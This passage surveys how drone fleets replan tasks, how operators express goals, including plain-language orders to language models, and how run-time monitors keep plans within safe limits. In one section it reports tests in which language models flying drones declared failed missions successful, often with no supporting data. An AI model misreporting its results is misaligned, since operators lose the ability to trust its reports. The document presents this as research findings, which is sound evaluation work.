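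The alternative is to release T3 for new bids as well. C again starts with T5, at 69.83. T3 would then add only 44.01 points to C's route, so A, which has no tasks left, wins T3 with a bid of 51.33.

| Plan | T5 reached | T3 reached | Total for T1, T3, T4 and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C keeps T3 | Minute 7, by C | Minute 16, by C | About 285.3 |
| T3 released for new bids | Minute 7, by C | Minute 13, by A | About 292.6 |

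The 7.3-point gain comes entirely from reaching T3 three minutes sooner and is calculated as if bidding took no time. If both aircraft hovered while bidding, the advantage over an instant repair would disappear after about 73 seconds.

Repair can also do much worse than this. If the report of T5 had come at minute 2, C would have held both T4 and T3 and could not have bid. A would have won T5 unopposed and flown nearly the whole length of the valley to reach it at minute 22, for a total of about 270.2 points. *Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic, Time-Sensitive Tasks* (Buckman, 2018) describes the same problem with shared taxis that are already full. Its remedy lets a full vehicle drop its lowest-bid task to bid on a new one, but the vehicle must subtract the dropped task's value from the new bid. This helps when the new task is worth far more than the old one. In the valley, C would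 bid only 69.83 − 66.34 = 3.49 points and still lose to A.

Buckman points out a subtler problem with repair, which is that an aircraft with a long task list tends to put a new task at the end, because visiting it earlier would delay the others. A valuable task would have entered the route early if it had been there from the start. A full replan removes this bias because every aircraft begins again with an empty list.

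A full replan can be slow because it may again need up to D rounds of messages per task, where D is the number of radio hops across the fleet. If the team bids only on the new task, it needs about D rounds in total. A full replan can also change every aircraft's route just to add one house.

### Replanning part of the allocation

Buckman and colleagues offer a compromise, CBBA with partial replanning. When a new task appears, the aircraft release some of their existing tasks and bid on those together with the new one.

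An aircraft can release tasks only from the end of its bundle, where its bids are lowest. Each bid depends on the tasks claimed before it, so releasing a task from the middle would undermine the later bids, and the team might never agree.

In the local version, every aircraft releases the same number of tasks. In the team-wide version, the fleet releases the tasks with the lowest bids overall, so some aircraft may release several and others none. If the team had already agreed on the old plan, the team-wide version reaches a new agreement within (r + 1) × D rounds, where r is the number of released tasks. With 80 tasks, a full replan may take 81 × D rounds, while releasing only 24 tasks lowers the limit to 25 × D.

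This lets the team choose r to fit the time it has. With ten seconds available, at most three hops between aircraft, and a tenth of a second per hop, it can release about 33 tasks. The local version has no such guarantee. An aircraft with only one task has to release it even if the rest of the auction depended on that bid, and this can reopen the whole allocation.

Buckman and colleagues ran 100 simulated missions with eight drones and 80 tasks, and added eight new tasks one after another. They compared four strategies: no release, a full reset, and the two partial versions, each with 24 released tasks. No release needed the fewest rounds and a full reset needed the most, with the team-wide version in between. The local version was faster than a full reset on average, but in some missions it took as many rounds.

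The partial replan scored closer to the full reset than bidding on the new task alone did. Results varied a lot, and in some missions the quick repair matched or beat the full reset. This can happen because CBBA always takes the best-looking task first, which is not always the best choice overall. Releasing tasks should help more when the aircraft are nearly full, as C was at minute 2.

Full resets can leave drones without an agreed plan when tasks arrive quickly. In one run in Buckman's thesis, this lasted about three seconds because new tasks came in faster than the team could settle the old ones. With a partial reset or none, the drones agreed before each new arrival. Buckman also tested the partial method on four small networked computers that were not flying, using 100 different sets of tasks. The number of bidding rounds rose with the number of released tasks, as the theory predicts.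 In his simulations, the drones moved slowly compared with the bidding, which makes agreement easier than it would be for fast aircraft.

Sometimes the team can skip the full replan. In Buckman's test, each aircraft calculates how much it would gain by fitting the new task into its current route, and how much the task would be worth if it dropped its other tasks and flew straight there. The team then divides the highest gain by the highest worth. A ratio close to 1 means that a full replan would add little.

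He tried this on 3,000 simulated missions. The quick repair's results ranged from half as good as a full replan's to 50% better. When the ratio was at least 0.75, they clustered around 95% of the full replan's, with much less spread. For T5 in the valley, the ratio is 47.50 / 69.83, or 0.68, so the team would replan, even though the repair achieves 87% of the possible gain. The test underrates the repair because it assumes that somebody else will pick up the dropped tasks with no penalty.

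Involving fewer aircraft also saves time. In a large fleet, the drone that finds an urgent task can work out how long remains before a drone must set off, and invite only the aircraft that can agree by then. Buckman allows three message delays for each hop. If a message takes half a second to travel one hop and six seconds remain, drones up to four hops away can take part, and the others leave the task alone.

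### Plans that keep changing

Frequent replanning wastes time and battery that the score of each new plan does not count. A drone that turns round halfway to a house has wasted the flight so far and must use more battery to fly back. Suppose a drone starts midway between two houses that are 6 km apart, flies 1 km a minute, and has its destination switched from one house to the other every minute. It flies a kilometre towards one house, comes back, and starts again, which engineers call churning. After ten minutes it has used ten minutes of battery and reached neither house.

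Sensor noise alone can make a drone keep switching targets. Bertuccelli and colleagues simulated two drones and three targets whose scores came from imperfect sensors. The planner responded to each new reading as if the situation had really changed, so one drone kept switching between targets until near the end of its flight, then settled on the wrong one. Replanning more often would have made matters worse, because the planner was reacting to sensor errors.

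The remedy was to add a bonus to a task's score for the aircraft already assigned to it. Small fluctuations then no longer changed the assignment, and in the same scenario the drone went to the right target. CBBA is still guaranteed to reach agreement with this change.

However, the size of the bonus is a matter of judgement. If C had received four extra points for T3 in the valley, it would have valued that house at 70.34, just above the 69.83 for T5. It would then have claimed T3 first and kept it, and the team would have missed a real improvement of 7.3 points. The bonus should be larger when information is unreliable and smaller when it is certain, such as a confirmed call from a house. Bertuccelli and colleagues let the user set the bonus and were working on a way to adjust it automatically.

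They also suggest that constant reassignment may lead operators to make more mistakes. A plan that changes less often is both easier to supervise and more efficient to fly. How often software should ask people to approve changes is a separate question.

### Bidding without a common clock

Bidding needs a connected network, because two aircraft cannot resolve a conflict that neither has detected. CBBA's guarantee still holds when the fleet is not fully connected at every moment, as long as the links that open and close over a limited period together connect every aircraft.

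The original CBBA also needs all the aircraft to build their bundles at the same time and then exchange messages at the same time. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, explain why this is hard to arrange in practice. If each round has a fixed length, fast aircraft sit idle when it is too long and slow ones miss the round when it is too short. The aircraft could instead wait until all of them have replied, but then one broken link holds up the whole fleet.

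In the asynchronous version, each aircraft builds its bundle and processes messages on its own schedule. Every bid includes the time it was made, so a late message does not overwrite newer information. The rules for comparing bids now also determine whether the receiver passes anything on. Aircraft transmit nothing when they have no useful information to add, which reduces radio traffic.

When eight simulated aircraft received 35 tasks at once, they sent 956 messages, most of them within a tenth of a second. In another run, the team started with ten tasks and received one more every 0.2 seconds. Each new task triggered about 50 messages, and the messages stopped before the next task arrived. When tasks arrived every 0.05 seconds, the messages rarely stopped, but the traffic did not keep growing.

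A team in that situation never reaches a point when every aircraft has finished planning. Johnson and colleagues therefore let each aircraft decide when to act. If it has received nothing that affects its own tasks for a certain time, it treats its plan as settled, even if others are still bidding. An aircraft can also drop its whole bundle and rebuild it without forcing the rest of the fleet to start again. This helps when a task appears near a remote drone and matters to few others.

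A planner that responds to a poor connection by sending more messages can make the connection worse. Buckman spread six small computers over one floor of an MIT building and had them pass information across the network by ordinary Wi-Fi. Repeating each message up to ten times raised its chance of delivery to nearly 100%. With more repeats, the computers interfered with each other's transmissions, and the chance fell as low as 20%.

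### When the fleet splits into isolated groups

Asynchronous bidding needs no common clock, but it still relies on messages getting through eventually. Liu and Zhang designed CC-OPI for fleets whose messages may never arrive. In their main simulation, ten drones deliver medicine or food to 30 people in a 10 km by 10 km area, and their radios reach only 250 metres. On average, a drone has 0.16 others within range. There are about 15 meetings between pairs of drones in a whole mission, with a median length of 12 seconds.

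A CC-OPI drone never stops to wait for agreement. It flies its own plan and negotiates whenever it meets another drone. The bidding rules come from Performance Impact (PI), a relative of CBBA in which aircraft compare how much flight time a task costs its present holder with how much it would cost somebody else. Liu and Zhang add several rules for a fleet that is mostly out of contact:

- A task looks more expensive the further it lies from the drone's launch point. Drones that started in different places therefore tend to stay in different areas, and rarely choose the same task even when they cannot talk.
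- Once a drone is within 50 metres of its next task, or has begun work on it, no other drone can take the task away.
- Each drone keeps a list of completed tasks and merges it with the list of every drone it meets. News of finished work spreads in this way without a connected network.
- When a task has less than 700 seconds left and nobody seems to be looking after it, the distance penalty no longer applies, and a drone with room in its plan may cross the map to reach it.

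The study compared CC-OPI with planners in which the drones agree on a plan once before departure and keep to it, and with planners in which they keep bidding for tasks in flight. Another method gave each drone a fixed territory around its launch point and let it help with urgent tasks elsewhere once it had finished its own. The percentages leave out tasks that no suitable drone could have reached in time.

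| Method | Radio contact | Tasks reached on time |
|---|---|---|
| CC-OPI | 250 m | 79% |
| PI, bidding in flight | 250 m | 73% |
| Fixed territories | 250 m | 72% |
| CBBA, bidding in flight | 250 m | 71% |
| PI, planned once | 250 m | 60% |
| CBBA, planned once | 250 m | 59% |
| PI, planned once | Whole fleet | 84% |
| CBBA, planned once | Whole fleet | 82% |

Most of the improvement comes from replanning in flight. Across all fleet sizes, running PI repeatedly in flight instead of once gained about 12 percentage points, and CC-OPI's own rules added about 7. Fixed territories did as well as PI with bidding in flight, so a fire commander who draws sensible boundaries on a map before take-off may get much of the benefit without any negotiation between drones.

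A version of PI that tries to assign as many tasks as possible was the best planner when the whole fleet could communicate, reaching 90% of the tasks, but by far the worst with 250-metre radios, reaching only 25%. It depends on rearranging the entire team's allocation, which does harm when each drone has information about only part of it.

Liu and Zhang also switched on CC-OPI's rules one at a time. The distance penalty and the emergency rule raised completion by 2.5 and 2.2 percentage points. The lock on nearly finished tasks added 1.2 points and cut the messages per completed task from about 101 to 52, because drones stopped reopening decisions they had almost carried out. CBBA, which has no such protection, had a median of 660 changes of ownership per mission in flight, against 19 for CC-OPI. The gap is very large, but the two figures are not directly comparable because CBBA's also includes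 every task that an aircraft drops after being outbid.

When half of all radio messages also failed to arrive, the method's task completion did not change measurably, although reassignments wasted 7.5 km more flight. When ten extra tasks appeared during the mission, completion of the original tasks fell by only 1.8 percentage points. That second test favoured the method, because every drone learned of each new task at once, even if it was out of radio contact. Much of this research makes the same assumption. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that CBBA, too, requires the whole team to know that a task exists. A drone that spots somebody on a roof while out of contact can only respond alone or carry the news until it meets another drone.

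The simulation's unlimited battery life is a more serious limitation. CC-OPI's drones wasted 44.7 km of the 105 km they flew (43%) on tasks that they then lost to another drone. Real drones with small batteries would have to land earlier, so the 79% is probably too high for them. The result for fixed territories, where drones wasted 77 km, would drop even more. No drones fail in the simulation either, so the results do not show what happens when one disappears while the others are out of range.

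### Planners trained in simulation

The methods described so far follow rules that engineers wrote. A planner can also learn its rules by reinforcement learning, in which software runs thousands of simulated missions and gradually favours the choices that earned the most reward. Training is slow but happens before the flight. In the air, the trained planner, called a policy, can choose the next assignment almost at once, which makes it attractive for replanning.

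*Towards Reliable Aerial Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (2026) describes such a planner for teams of air and ground vehicles. On missions of the size it had trained on, its fastest version produced plans 6–9% worse than the best ones found, compared with 13–16% for a hand-written heuristic. When the planner generated 1,024 candidate plans and kept the best, its plans were 0.8–2.3% worse. On larger missions than any in its training, the learned planner still beat the heuristic by 10–13% in mission time. But the fastest version, which operators would most want in an emergency, produced plans 10–14% worse than the best ones found.

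A different kind of mission may cause more trouble than a larger or smaller one. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) tests learned coordinators for aerial firefighting and finds that a specialist, trained on a single scenario, can perform badly in another. A coordinator trained on several scenarios, with the same total amount of training, did about as well as each specialist in that specialist's own scenario and clearly better than every specialist across both test scenarios. Varied training evidently helps, but tests on two scenarios provide little evidence of how a coordinator would handle a fire unlike either of them.

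Learned planners also compete with bidding on scale. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Heterogeneous Task Allocation Under Spatio-Temporal Environmental Uncertainty* (2026), a learned policy handled up to 100 robots and 400 tasks and finished its missions sooner than several other methods, including CBBA. But a learned policy has no equivalent of CBBA's 50% guarantee, which holds for any mission that meets its conditions, so its performance is known only for missions on which it has been tested. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, address this weakness by letting learned models propose actions that a separate set of fixed rules can veto. They report that their system coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft.

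### Replanning in real flights

Most of these results come from simulation, though MIT researchers have flown decentralised planners outdoors. The best-known military trials were part of CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In November 2018, DARPA announced tests in Arizona with up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. A human mission commander set the objectives, and the aircraft then divided the work and responded to targets that appeared during the flight, in scenarios without communications or GPS. When they lost contact with the commander, they continued with their existing objectives.

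The CODE tests are good evidence that real aircraft can replan as a team while cut off from their operator, but it is hard to judge how well they do it because DARPA's announcement gave no success rates and no comparison with a simpler method. That comparison would be worth making in flight, since fixed territories, which are simpler, did well in Liu and Zhang's simulation.

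## How a person tells the fleet what to achieve

In the CODE trials, a human commander set the objectives and the aircraft worked out how to meet them. Setting an objective is difficult because the planning software can use only numbers, places, tasks and limits. An operator can supply these by changing the weights in the objective function, calling a named play, or giving an order in plain language for a language model to translate.

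| Method | What the operator enters | What the planner receives | Where meaning can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the objective function | Which goals matter now | New weights in the scoring formula | Goals that have no weight, and rankings that the controls cannot express |
| Calling a play | The play's name and a few details | A prepared set of tasks | Situations that no play fits, and details left at their default values |
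| Plain language | A spoken or written order | Tasks, places and limits extracted by a language model | Ambiguous words, unstated limits and wrong translations |

### Changing what the planner values

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) measured the effect of letting operators change the planner's weights during a mission. The 30 participants were students and researchers, and only one had military experience. Each supervised four simulated vehicles (two search drones, an armed drone and a boat) in two 20-minute missions. The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves using CBBA, and the operator could not assign a task to a particular vehicle.

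The planner could score plans on five criteria: area covered, search tasks assigned, targets tracked, hostile targets destroyed and fuel saved. One group of ten had a fixed formula, another could select one criterion at a time, and the last could select any combination. In outline, the score of a plan for the groups with a choice was

score = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w₅q₅

where q is how well the plan does on a criterion and w is its weight. A selected criterion had a weight of 1 and an unselected one 0.05, except that destroying targets had a weight of 0 unless the operator selected it. If each q runs from 0 to 1, a gain of 0.06 on a selected criterion outweighs losing an unselected one completely. The researchers offered only on and off because people who start from a suggested number tend to adjust it too little.

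Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups. In the mission where orders changed, the single-criterion group found the most targets in the first five minutes, when finding targets was the top priority. But three of its members also destroyed a target while their orders forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the interface made no difference, all three would be in that group by chance only about 3% of the time. The planner could schedule an attack only after the operator had selected the criterion for destroying targets, and the operator then had to approve the launch, so the approval step did not prevent these mistakes. Clare and colleagues suspect that constantly switching criteria caused them. The single-criterion group changed its selection an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 for the group that could combine criteria.

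People who could combine criteria rated their own performance and confidence highest. They also answered questions about the mission more accurately than the single-criterion group, and corrected the labels of unidentified targets more often than the fixed-formula group. Their workload was no higher. But they were no more satisfied with the plans, and one complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

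The controls may explain some of this frustration. Ten minutes into one mission, new orders put tracking first, saving fuel second and destroying targets third. Operators could not enter that ranking in either interface, because checkboxes give every selected goal the same weight.

Operators who can change the formula may also pursue goals that nobody gave them. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier study in which six people planned drone missions before take-off, with instructions to maximise target value and minimise mission time. The interface with fixed weights produced the best plans by those two measures. But the participants had also considered other factors, such as risk, when choosing their plans, and they still preferred the interface that gave them the most control. This could be a failure to follow instructions, but the instructions could equally have left out something that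 mattered.

### Calling a play

Operators tend to think about what they want to achieve, not about numerical weights. The Playbook approach, developed by Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, fits this better than setting weights does. It works like a coach calling a play by name, with every player knowing their part. Each play is a template for a common task, and the operator chooses one and fills in the details.

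For a "search the riverbank" play in the flooded valley, the operator might enter a stretch of river, a number of drones and a deadline. The software would plan the search legs, divide them among the drones and choose a place to land. It would take everything else, such as the altitude, from the template. An altitude that suits open fields may be wrong for a street full of trees, and an operator in a hurry may not think to change it.

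Each play works in much the same way every time, so operators can rehearse it and learn what to expect. According to Clare and colleagues, Playbook worked in an experiment but may be too limiting for complex and unpredictable missions. For example, a fire commander cannot ask a drone to hover outside a window and relay a conversation if nobody prepared that play.

Grosvenor and colleagues use a similar short vocabulary in GURU's design for supervising teams of aircraft. A slow planning layer picks a goal and a course, such as "direct" or "disperse", and faster layers turn these into short trajectories and flight commands. Fixed rules reject a course if too few aircraft are active or their radio links are inadequate. The human sets the intent and the limits, handles exceptions and authorises important actions.

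The prototype has been tested only in simulation, with preset courses and no human operator. A mission succeeded if at least half of the aircraft reached the target area. Between two rounds of training, the success rate rose from 56.1% to 69.5%, but the share of missions with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. This could happen because the controller weighs the distance between aircraft against other goals, which can outweigh it. Anyone who calls "disperse" presumably expects the aircraft not to hit each other, but this prototype does not guarantee that.

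A language model can also choose the play. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, describe OpenGo, a robot system whose model can pick only from skills that engineers have written, reviewed and tested in simulation. They consider this inherently safer, but engineers must write a separate skill for every use. TypeFly, a drone system covered in *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), instead restricts the model to a small programming language with commands such as take off, move and rotate. It produces a plan in under half a second, about ten times faster than a model writing unrestricted code.

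### From a sentence to a mission

An operator using unrestricted language can ask for things that nobody prepared in advance. Suppose drone B is out of action from the start, and A and C are waiting at opposite ends of the valley. The fire commander says, "Check the four houses, care home first, and keep away from the rescue helicopter."

The language model first parses the order, splitting it into actions, places and conditions. In an example from *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025), an order to fly over the west side of a bridge and take a photo becomes an action, a location and a mission type. The commander's order becomes four visits, a rule about their sequence and a limit on where the drones may fly.

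Next, the system has to ground the words by linking them to places on a map. It must work out which building is the care home, and it needs live data to locate the helicopter, which a map does not show. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues have the model put one point on each building but spread points across a lake or forest, because a drone sent to a single point in the middle of a lake would not survey the whole lake. Their software also discards answers in which the points for buildings form an evenly spaced straight line, since this suggests that the model made them up.

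The result has to become a formal task list. Many systems use temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". If T3 is the care home, a literal translation of "care home first" is

(¬T1 ∧ ¬T2 ∧ ¬T4) U T3

which means that no drone may check T1, T2 or T4 until one has checked T3. C needs eight minutes to get there. It passes T4 at minute 3 but may not check it, while A waits at T1. The drones therefore check T3 and T1 at minute 8, and T2 and T4 at minute 13.

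The commander probably meant that nothing should delay the check on the care home. Under that reading, A can check T1 at minute 3 and T2 at minute 8, while C checks T4 at minute 3 and still reaches the care home at minute 8. The literal version delays the other three houses by five to ten minutes without getting a drone to the care home any sooner. But the literal command is valid logic, and a planner would carry it out without reporting an error.

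Before the flight, software can check that the formula is well formed, that the fleet can carry it out and that no route crosses a no-fly zone. None of these checks would detect the misunderstanding about the care home. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that after a wrong translation the planner will "faithfully optimize for the wrong task". *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) claims correctness for a language-driven robot planner only on the condition that the translation, the links to the map and the model of the robot's actions are right.

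The system therefore has to read the plan back to the operator. The search-and-rescue system in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) proposes a plan and runs it only after the operator confirms. If the operator objects, for instance because of a sudden gust the model does not know about, the objection becomes a high-priority constraint on the next plan. Operators can still miss a mistake in a plan they approve, as Olson and Sarter's pilots did, so the paper's claim that this process completely removes the risk of language-model errors during execution is too strong.

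### How often it works

Success rates look high when the order is clear and software other than the language model does most of the calculation. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) reports that over 97% of medium- and long-range missions succeeded across 2,000 pairs of US airports. An order to fly between two named airports is hard to misunderstand, though.

Sautenkov and colleagues started from vaguer orders, such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire." They simulated 255 missions with one to five drones and three language models, and the drones located the incident in 244 of them (95.7%). In five of the 11 failures, the language model placed no waypoint near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its onboard image-checking model did not report it. The incidents were artificial images added to satellite maps, and the researchers tuned the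 image checker on the same maps, so the success rate would probably be lower in a real village.

In an earlier prototype, the language model itself wrote the code for assigning routes. One model silently rescaled the map coordinates, which shifted every route. The researchers then moved route assignment into a fixed tool that every model has to use.

Other groups have found that models need this kind of support. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on simulated drone missions, including area coverage, formation flying and crop irrigation. The models were unreliable even on simple tasks unless they had planning tools and software that intervened when they went wrong. The six included GPT-5.2 and others of that generation, so newer models may do better.

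In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the language model a narrower role. Temporal logic determines the order in which tasks may be done, the model breaks each task into steps, and a conventional scheduler assigns the steps to robots. They tested the system in simulated emergencies at a chemical plant, using 14 aircraft and 26 ground robots. It completed 96% of tasks on average, compared with 76% for the best alternative and less than 26% for systems in which a language model directly wrote each robot's actions.

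That system can also revise a plan when conditions differ from what it expected. For one gas fire, the preferred method needed a metal mesh. A drone searched for two minutes without finding one, so the system switched to water, and a drone found a source 35 seconds later. Breaking a task into steps took 18 seconds on average, while assigning the steps took 0.6 seconds, so in a fast emergency most of the wait comes from the language model and the operator working out the steps.

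Grosvenor and colleagues restrict language models even further. In GURU, the models translate a person's intent into structured records and help people review evidence, but make no consequential decisions.

The tests by Ramos Silva and Burke show how models fail when they fly a drone command by command. In 1,037 scored trials, 22 models each flew one aircraft at a time, nearly always in simulation. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 attempts, because a model has no clock and can pass the time only by issuing another command. Eight of the eleven main models passed at least 90% of the routine missions on one autopilot when hovering time was not counted, but only one did when it was.

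Of the 124 failed trials, the model reported 62 as successes. In some of these, the flight software had replied "success" when it accepted a command, and the model treated this as confirmation that the drone had arrived. In 34 of the 62, nothing from the software supported the claim. One model's final message both declared the mission complete and gave a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. Operators should therefore check the flight data to find out what the fleet did, rather than rely on the model's summary.

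For fixed missions, an ordinary script did better than the models. It passed all eight missions tested on one autopilot, flew them faster and kept exact time. The models were useful when an order required looking something up. When asked to fly to the nearest hospital and back, they used a map service to find it and succeeded in 37 of 51 trials. This figure somewhat overstates their success, because 27 trials had failed before the researchers fixed three defects in their own software and repeated the affected flights.

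### Orders that leave something out

In the hospital task, the model had to look up a missing fact, but the goal was clear. Real orders can be ambiguous or omit limits that seem too obvious to mention. Researchers have tested language-driven planners much less on these problems. One of the 108 test orders in *PEACE* (2026) is "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3", which has only one sensible reading. Ramos Silva and Burke did not test ambiguous orders or changes of plan in flight, and Sautenkov and colleagues used one fixed sentence for each type of incident.

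*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) examines 112 engineering requirements from two aerospace systems. GPT-4o identified individual statements well but had trouble with time limits that the text only implied. It also lost logical links, for example by turning "if A, then B" into separate facts, and carried the mistake into later steps. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the errors are still hard to notice because the formula looks complete.

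In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a real drone received an order to search several areas within a fixed time and stay out of every no-fly zone. It did so and found a person waiting for rescue. This shows that the whole chain from order to flight can work in the air, but a single flight with explicit limits is little evidence of how well it works when an order leaves them out.

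An order that seems clear can still leave a choice to the software. "Check the houses", for example, leaves open how thoroughly to look elsewhere. The system of Sautenkov and colleagues makes that choice without asking the operator. It visits at most 15 points, which took one drone 505 seconds on average, while photographing the whole map would have taken 2,432 seconds. The shorter flight may be the right choice when a house is burning, but it can miss a fire in a barn that the model did not mark.

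*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a planner for incomplete orders, in which the user gives only the general intent. A drone scouts ahead to give a ground robot a better map before the robot sets off. Scouting can reveal a blocked road but not whether the user would prefer a quick answer or a complete one, so the system has to ask about that preference or at least state what it has assumed.

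### The Orchestrator challenge

The US military is trying to build plain-language command for whole fleets. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy. The challenge offers up to $100 million in awards for software that turns a commander's voice, text and touch input into actions by vehicles from different makers (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). Companies must complete each stage to enter the next.

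Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Warfare Group, wanted people to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also wanted the human to keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why", which may be harder to achieve. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes earlier naval trials that used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres or drones in choreographed ones, so those trials offer little guidance.

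On 19 November 2026, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) announced that the programme had advanced. The announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), describes software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. It quotes an official who expects the software to reduce operators' workload, but gives no success rates, fleet sizes or measurements of operators. The department says it will publish results when the challenge ends, and until then there is no public evidence of how well the software works.

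The contest has also raised the question of which companies are willing to build such software. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google told the government on 11 February that it was leaving, even though its proposal had been successful. Records Bloomberg reviewed indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* says that Google officially cited a lack of resources, and that xAI, Palantir and OpenAI also advanced past the first round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal.

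Google still does other military work. The week its exit became public, it extended a contract that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. If ethics did decide the matter, Google probably objected to building this particular system. The withdrawal is not evidence that the technology failed.

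### Whether easy command helps the operator predict the fleet

Giving an order in one sentence saves the operator effort at the start, but some of that effort is then spent on checking later. In the missions that Sautenkov and colleagues simulated, the operator's sentence stayed the same length however many drones flew, but a typical mission returned 37 images to look through. For wildfires, typically only 57% of the reported images showed the fire. The operator was also busy in the 11-minute chemical plant mission, where Chen, Zhu and colleagues counted 140 operator inputs, or about one every five seconds. They nevertheless report 77% fewer interventions than with other systems.

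Reading the formal plan back to the operator may help less than engineers hope. In the experiment in *STL* (2023), 62 people judged whether a set of temporal logic rules would guarantee that a team won a simulated game of capture the flag. They were right only 45% of the time on average and tended to accept rules that did not guarantee a win. People familiar with formal methods were often overconfident. A fire commander should not have to approve the formula for "care home first". A map with arrival times would show at once that C flies past T4 without checking it.

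Forecasts could also help. Sautenkov and colleagues found that the second drone accounts for half of the flight time that adding drones can save, because every drone still has to fly to the area and back. They suggest showing operators the expected time for each fleet size before launch, but have not yet tested this with them. A time forecast would not show which buildings the fleet will skip.

Named plays probably make a fleet easiest to predict, since operators can practise them, while plain language lets operators ask for the widest range of things. This is a guess, because none of these studies compared all three methods with the same people and the same mission. The MIT experiment tested how well operators knew the state of the mission, not how well they could predict what the planner would do next. A direct test would be to have operators mark, just before launch, which houses the fleet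 will visit, in what order, and which it will leave out, and then compare their answers with the flight.

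## How a new plan is kept within safe limits

Like operators, the engineers who must test the planner cannot predict the fleet's next plan. Even a small fleet has far more possible plans than anyone can test, and each plan can meet different winds, radio failures and battery levels. Showing that the planner is safe by logging flight hours is also impractical. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand drones flying day and night would need 114 years to log that many hours, and their software would change many times in that period.

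Aircraft makers usually assess the risk of each part failing before the aircraft enters service. The standards body ASTM calls this design-time assurance in its standard F3269-21, which describes run-time assurance as an alternative or addition. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor checks the complex planner during flight and overrides it when the planner is about to break a safety limit.

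### A simple monitor over a complex planner

The monitor repeats three steps, often several times a second:

1. The planner proposes a command, such as flying on towards the next house.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft, and whether a fallback manoeuvre could still keep it within every limit from there.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the fallback takes over, for instance by turning the aircraft away or making it hover.

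*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) gives the same rule for satellites. If x is the aircraft's current state (its position, speed and heading) and S is the set of safe states, then

command = the planner's, if the path predicted from x stays inside S
command = the fallback's, otherwise

S leaves out some states that break no limit at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time, so it is not in S.

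Engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback to a high standard, but not the planner. A more complex planner does not add to this work, and engineers need not repeat it after every planner update. Fighters already carry such a monitor, which pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to people's confidence in a planner, not make up for a lack of it.

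As a worked example, suppose a fixed-wing drone flies at 20 metres per second straight towards the no-fly zone around a rescue helicopter. Its fallback is a level turn, banked at 30 degrees. The radius of such a turn is R = V² / (g · tan φ), where V is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the bank angle. Here R is about 71 metres, so the drone comes 71 metres closer to the zone before it is flying parallel to the edge. The monitor checks twice a second and the drone takes a second to bank, which can use up another 30 metres. With 5 metres for position error, the planner may keep control only while

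distance to the edge > 30 + 71 + 5 = 106 metres

At 40 metres per second, the turning radius would be about 280 metres. The drone also needs more room in a tailwind of 8 metres per second, about 168 metres. A monitor that assumes still air would start the turn at 106 metres, and the drone would end up some 57 metres inside the zone even though the monitor had worked as designed.

The check can also produce a countdown. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a method called gatekeeper, which calculates how long the planner can stay in control before the fallback has to start. In still air, a drone 306 metres from the edge has ten seconds. An operator could use this countdown, although it changes whenever the drone turns.

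### Blending instead of switching

Switching to a fallback interrupts the mission even when a small correction would be enough. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mix the two commands instead:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · fallback's command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the safe set, and β sets how early the fallback starts to act. The value of λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and is 1 at the edge.

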